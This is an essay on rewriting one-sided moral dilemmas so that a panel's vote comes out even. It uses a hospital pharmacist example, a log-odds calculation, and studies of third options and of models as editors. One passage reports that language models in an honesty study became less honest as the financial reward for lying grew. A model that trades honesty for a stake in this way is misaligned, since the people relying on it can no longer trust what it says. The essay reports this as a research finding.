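> A hospital pharmacist finds that a friend and colleague has been taking painkillers from the hospital's stock. The friend has already asked for treatment, the hospital has a no-punishment programme for staff in her position, and no patient was affected. Should the pharmacist report it?

Readers will probably favour reporting, mainly because of the no-punishment programme. The second step deletes the programme and the assurance about patients. The third step deletes the friend's request for treatment, which had nearly settled the matter.

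That leaves a pharmacist, a friend and some stolen painkillers. Most readers would probably still report her, because the theft is still going on and they don't know what a report would do to her. Deleting a detail also doesn't always remove it from readers' minds. Many people assume that a hospital has a support scheme for its staff, so the writer has to state in the new version that there isn't one.

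For the fourth step, the researcher lists the ways out that a sensible reader would try. The pharmacist could keep a quiet eye on the friend, persuade her to confess, move her to other work or send her on leave. Each needs an ordinary obstacle. The fifth step then adds facts that make reporting costly to someone other than the pharmacist. The result might be:

> A hospital pharmacist finds that a friend and colleague took painkillers from the hospital's stock for months. The friend stopped six weeks ago and has asked the pharmacist not to tell anyone. If she relapses, she could make a mistake that seriously harms a patient. The pharmacist starts a job in another city on Monday, and nobody else at the hospital knows. The hospital has no confidential treatment programme and must refer every theft to the licensing board, which would take away the friend's licence even if she confessed. She is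 raising a young daughter whose father has gone to court for custody, and losing her licence might decide the case. The pharmacy is too small to give her work away from patients' medicines, and she can't afford unpaid leave. Should the pharmacist report the friend or keep her secret?

The friend's six weeks without painkillers are a mitigating detail too, because they make silence less dangerous. But silence was the weaker side, so the detail makes the story more even. The danger to patients has to stay, or voters would be divided over something minor.

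Nobody has voted on this version, so any prediction of the split is a guess. A panel might still favour reporting by four to one, because many people put patients' safety ahead of almost anything that could happen to a colleague. Or the threat to the daughter might push most of them against reporting.

### Adjusting the story by votes

Suppose the researcher has finished the first four steps and 85% of a panel would report the friend. The odds of a vote for reporting are then 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7 to 1. The natural logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, is 1.73. At an even split the odds are 1 to 1 and the log-odds are 0. If each cost added to reporting lowers the log-odds by 0.6, an even split is 1.73/0.6 = 2.9 steps away, so the story needs about three new facts:

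| Costs added | Log-odds of reporting | Share who would report | Balance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 85% | 0.51 |
| 1 | 1.13 | 76% | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 63% | 0.93 |
| 3 | −0.07 | 48% | 1.00 |

Each fact shifts the log-odds by the same amount, but the first changes about 9 votes in 100 and the third about 15. This is because more people are close to changing sides when a panel is closely divided.

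The figure of 0.6 is invented, but a survey in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* suggests that it is realistic. The survey used 20 scenarios from the ambiguous half of Scherrer and colleagues' collection, in versions to which GPT-4o had added one detail in favour of breaking a moral rule. In one scenario, the only way to save hostages is to kill the leader of the gang that kidnapped them. One version adds that his death could prevent further crimes, another adds a recording of the hostages screaming, and a third makes the hostages the reader's own family. Each of the 132 participants saw only one version of each scenario.

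On average, spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule raised the log-odds of choosing to break it by 0.44. Describing suffering vividly raised them by 0.55, and adding a family tie or friendship raised them by 0.68. It would take between 2.6 and 3.9 changes of this size to bring an 85% majority for keeping the rule to an even split. The participants were mostly young Europeans who had been told to go with their first intuition, so a more reflective panel might move less.

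Those are averages, and the effect of individual details varied widely. Details hardly moved people when the right answer was already obvious, or when they repeated a consideration the story had already made vivid, such as more distress in a life-or-death emergency. For the pharmacist's friend, a third family hardship might add little once readers know that she could lose her daughter. The facts also depend on one another. The custody case matters only because a report would cost her the licence, so adding it before readers know about the licence would probably do nothing.

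Voting after each change is also wasteful. With 100 readers per version, a true step of 0.6 is about 1.6 standard errors, so chance could easily hide it. It is better to write five versions in advance, with zero to four added drawbacks, and give each reader one at random. A line fitted through the log-odds of all 500 votes would estimate the average step with a standard error of about 0.08. If the steps are unequal, the five results will stray from the line, and the researcher should pick the version whose vote is closest to even. That version then needs a vote from new readers, as does any story selected by its votes.

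Sometimes a writer can edit a dilemma by changing the size of one fact instead of adding new ones. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) uses dilemmas about honesty in which only a sum of money changes. In one, a manager praises the narrator for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake would cost the narrator a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The language models in the study tended to become less honest as the raise grew. But the raise matters only to the narrator, so increasing it strengthens the temptation without adding a second duty. In the pharmacist's story, the researcher could instead vary how long the friend would lose her licence, from three months to life.

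An even final vote could still come from two firmly opposed camps or from readers who don't much care. The researcher should therefore ask these voters, too, whether the option they rejected had a moral claim on the pharmacist.

### What happens when a compromise is on offer

Closing third options takes the most work of the five steps, and it is worth doing only if leaving one open would change the result. Choi and colleagues' June 2026 study of moral alternatives suggests that it would. One group of people judged 307 dilemmas with only the two original options, and another group judged the same dilemmas with a compromise and a reframed option added. Fifteen language models judged both versions.

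With four options available, the choices came out like this:

| Option chosen | People | Average of 15 models |
|---|---|---|
| Compromise | 36% | 38% |
| Reframed option | 25% | 22% |
| Either original option | 39% | 40% |

Both people and models chose the compromise most often, well ahead of the two original options, which averaged about 20% each. The close match between the columns is misleading because, unlike people, the models chose GPT-5's extra options far more often than human-written ones.

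Models and people also often disagreed about which dilemmas called for an extra option. The models chose one about 67% of the time where people had done so, and stayed with an original option 50% of the time where people had done that. Most of this difference arises because models chose an extra option about 60% of the time overall. Even a model that ignored the story but chose extra options at that rate would have matched people about 60% of the time where people chose an extra option and 40% where they didn't. Choi and colleagues instead interpret the 67% figure as a sign that people and models see the same need for balance.

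The question also encouraged compromise by asking the models to consider whether each option was ethical, feasible and helpful in resolving the conflict. When the researchers tried a neutral question on 12 of the models, all 12 chose the extra options less often. The average rate at which they did so fell from 58% to 49%, about what random choice would produce.

The extra options changed the totals and also the values behind the choices, as labelled by a Claude model. In the dilemmas drawn from films, adding the options raised wisdom's share of the labels for people's choices by 5.8 percentage points, while justice fell by 3.7 and truthfulness by 3.5. Models' choices shifted even further towards wisdom, and also away from freedom, which hardly changed for people. Different people judged the two versions, so this doesn't show anyone changing their mind, and the labels are a model's judgments.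 Still, it is what one would expect if a vote on "honesty or loyalty" became partly a vote on which plan was most sensible.

An extra option can even change how people judge the original ones. Choi and colleagues cite work by the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci on a version of the trolley problem in which the bystander can also sacrifice himself. With that option, people were much less willing to divert the trolley onto someone else.

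### Do closed exits make a dilemma artificial?

The same study supports an objection to ruling out every compromise. If people prefer an added option in about three dilemmas out of five, then looking for a compromise is a large part of ordinary moral judgement. A story that allows no compromise would leave that part out, and people might treat it as a puzzle instead of a decision they could face.

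However, three in five is not an estimate of how often real conflicts have a way out. Choi and colleagues set out to study what people do beyond two options, and say they didn't assume the original two were the only ones. They also told the people who wrote the extra options to skip any dilemma that proved intractable, so some conflicts with no good compromise may never have received a human-written extra option.

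Some real choices allow no compromise. Körner and Deutsch (2022), in *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life*, built a set of dilemmas from historical events. In one, parents must decide whether doctors should separate their conjoined twins, which would kill one daughter to save the other. Without the operation, both would die. The parents have no middle option, because the twins can't be partly separated and waiting amounts to refusing.

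Another of their cases is less clear-cut. In 2007, the head of the French biomedicine agency had to decide whether some hospitals should try out a new definition of death for organ donors. The change would provide many more usable organs, but a few patients who met the new definition could have been revived. Limiting the change to test hospitals is already a compromise that puts fewer people at risk, but the conflict is the same for a patient in one of those hospitals.

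These examples show that a dilemma without exits can be realistic, though not that such dilemmas are common. In two studies with 789 participants in total, people found the historical dilemmas more realistic, less absurd and more engaging than the usual trolley-style ones. In earlier research that Körner and Deutsch describe, about a third of participants found the trolley problem amusing, and about two thirds were amused by the version in which someone pushes a large man off a footbridge.

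So the objection is mostly about how a writer rules out other options. Readers told to "assume there is no other option" have to ignore what they know about the world, but they can picture a custody case or a small pharmacy. Plausibility affects readers' votes as well as their patience. Körner and Deutsch report that people were less willing to break a moral rule when a story's options and consequences were implausible.

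Carron, Brigaud and colleagues (2024), in *Being blind (or not) to scenarios used in sacrificial dilemmas*, found a similar effect with 334 French psychology students. They compared bare questions, such as whether the student would push a stranger off a bridge to save five workmen, with full stories that said this was the only way to save the five and spelled out who would live and die. The stories made students more willing to act, partly because the sacrifice seemed more likely to work, but didn't change how appropriate they thought it was. The stories also added a setting and characters, so the words "the only way" may not have caused the shift. Still, a writer should be wary of that phrase, because it can make one option sound necessary. "Reporting is the only way to protect patients" would rule out other options, but it would also be an argument for reporting.

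A dilemma doesn't need a realistic setting to produce a useful vote. In *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment*, people found a hospital triage dilemma more realistic when it was set in the pandemic, but they gave much the same answers. Their answers were weakly related to how far they believed the consequences the story described. In the pharmacist's story, then, whether readers believe the board would take away the licence matters more than whether they have ever met such a case.

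The repaired story puts a new job, a custody case, a tiny pharmacy and an empty bank account into one week, and some readers will notice the author arranging so much bad luck. The researcher could ask test readers to write down anything else they would try, then keep only the obstacles that block something they suggest. If nobody thinks of unpaid leave, the researcher can cut the sentence about it.

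A test of how well a model advises people should leave the exits open, since a good adviser looks for a way to protect both the patients and the friend. But a test of how people weigh those two duties has to close the exits, because otherwise many voters won't have to weigh the duties at all.

### Should a person or a model make the edits?

Models can write facts that change people's moral judgements. In *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?* (2023), a model wrote circumstances that make an action more or less acceptable, with reasons, and human annotators rated 85.9% of them valid. The hostage survey is stronger evidence because people voted on the edited stories, and GPT-4o's additions shifted their votes in the intended direction. But the researchers reviewed those additions by hand first, and they didn't test whether a person would have written better ones.

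Choi and colleagues directly compared people and models on one part of the job, thinking of third options. Raters compared options written by people and by three models, two at a time. The human compromises won 29% of their comparisons, while each model's won 57% or 58%. On feasibility alone, the human reframed options did about as well as GPT-5's (43% and 44%) and better than a Qwen model's (34%). The human writers were mostly working fast, with a target of at least 15 dilemmas in about two hours, so more time might have narrowed the gap.

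A researcher can ask a model for the best ways out of a dilemma, then revise the dilemma to rule out the ones that would work.

Models seem less reliable at leaving the rest of a text alone. In *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people rated models' edits to badly phrased arguments. Some of the edits that looked least like a human editor's work changed scattered words across a long passage, and one replaced a short phrase with a new sentence about adoption. Extra changes like these are a nuisance in an argument, but in a dilemma they could ruin the test. If a model told to delete the no-punishment programme also adds a kindly manager, the researcher can't tell which edit changed the vote. The researcher can avoid this by asking for only the changed sentence and pasting it into the old text by hand.

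None of these studies had people and models edit the same lopsided dilemmas. A fair test would give both the same 50 stories and the same five steps, then have new readers vote on the edited stories without knowing who had edited them. It should also count how many facts each editor changed, because an editor could get an even vote by writing a new story instead of repairing the old one.
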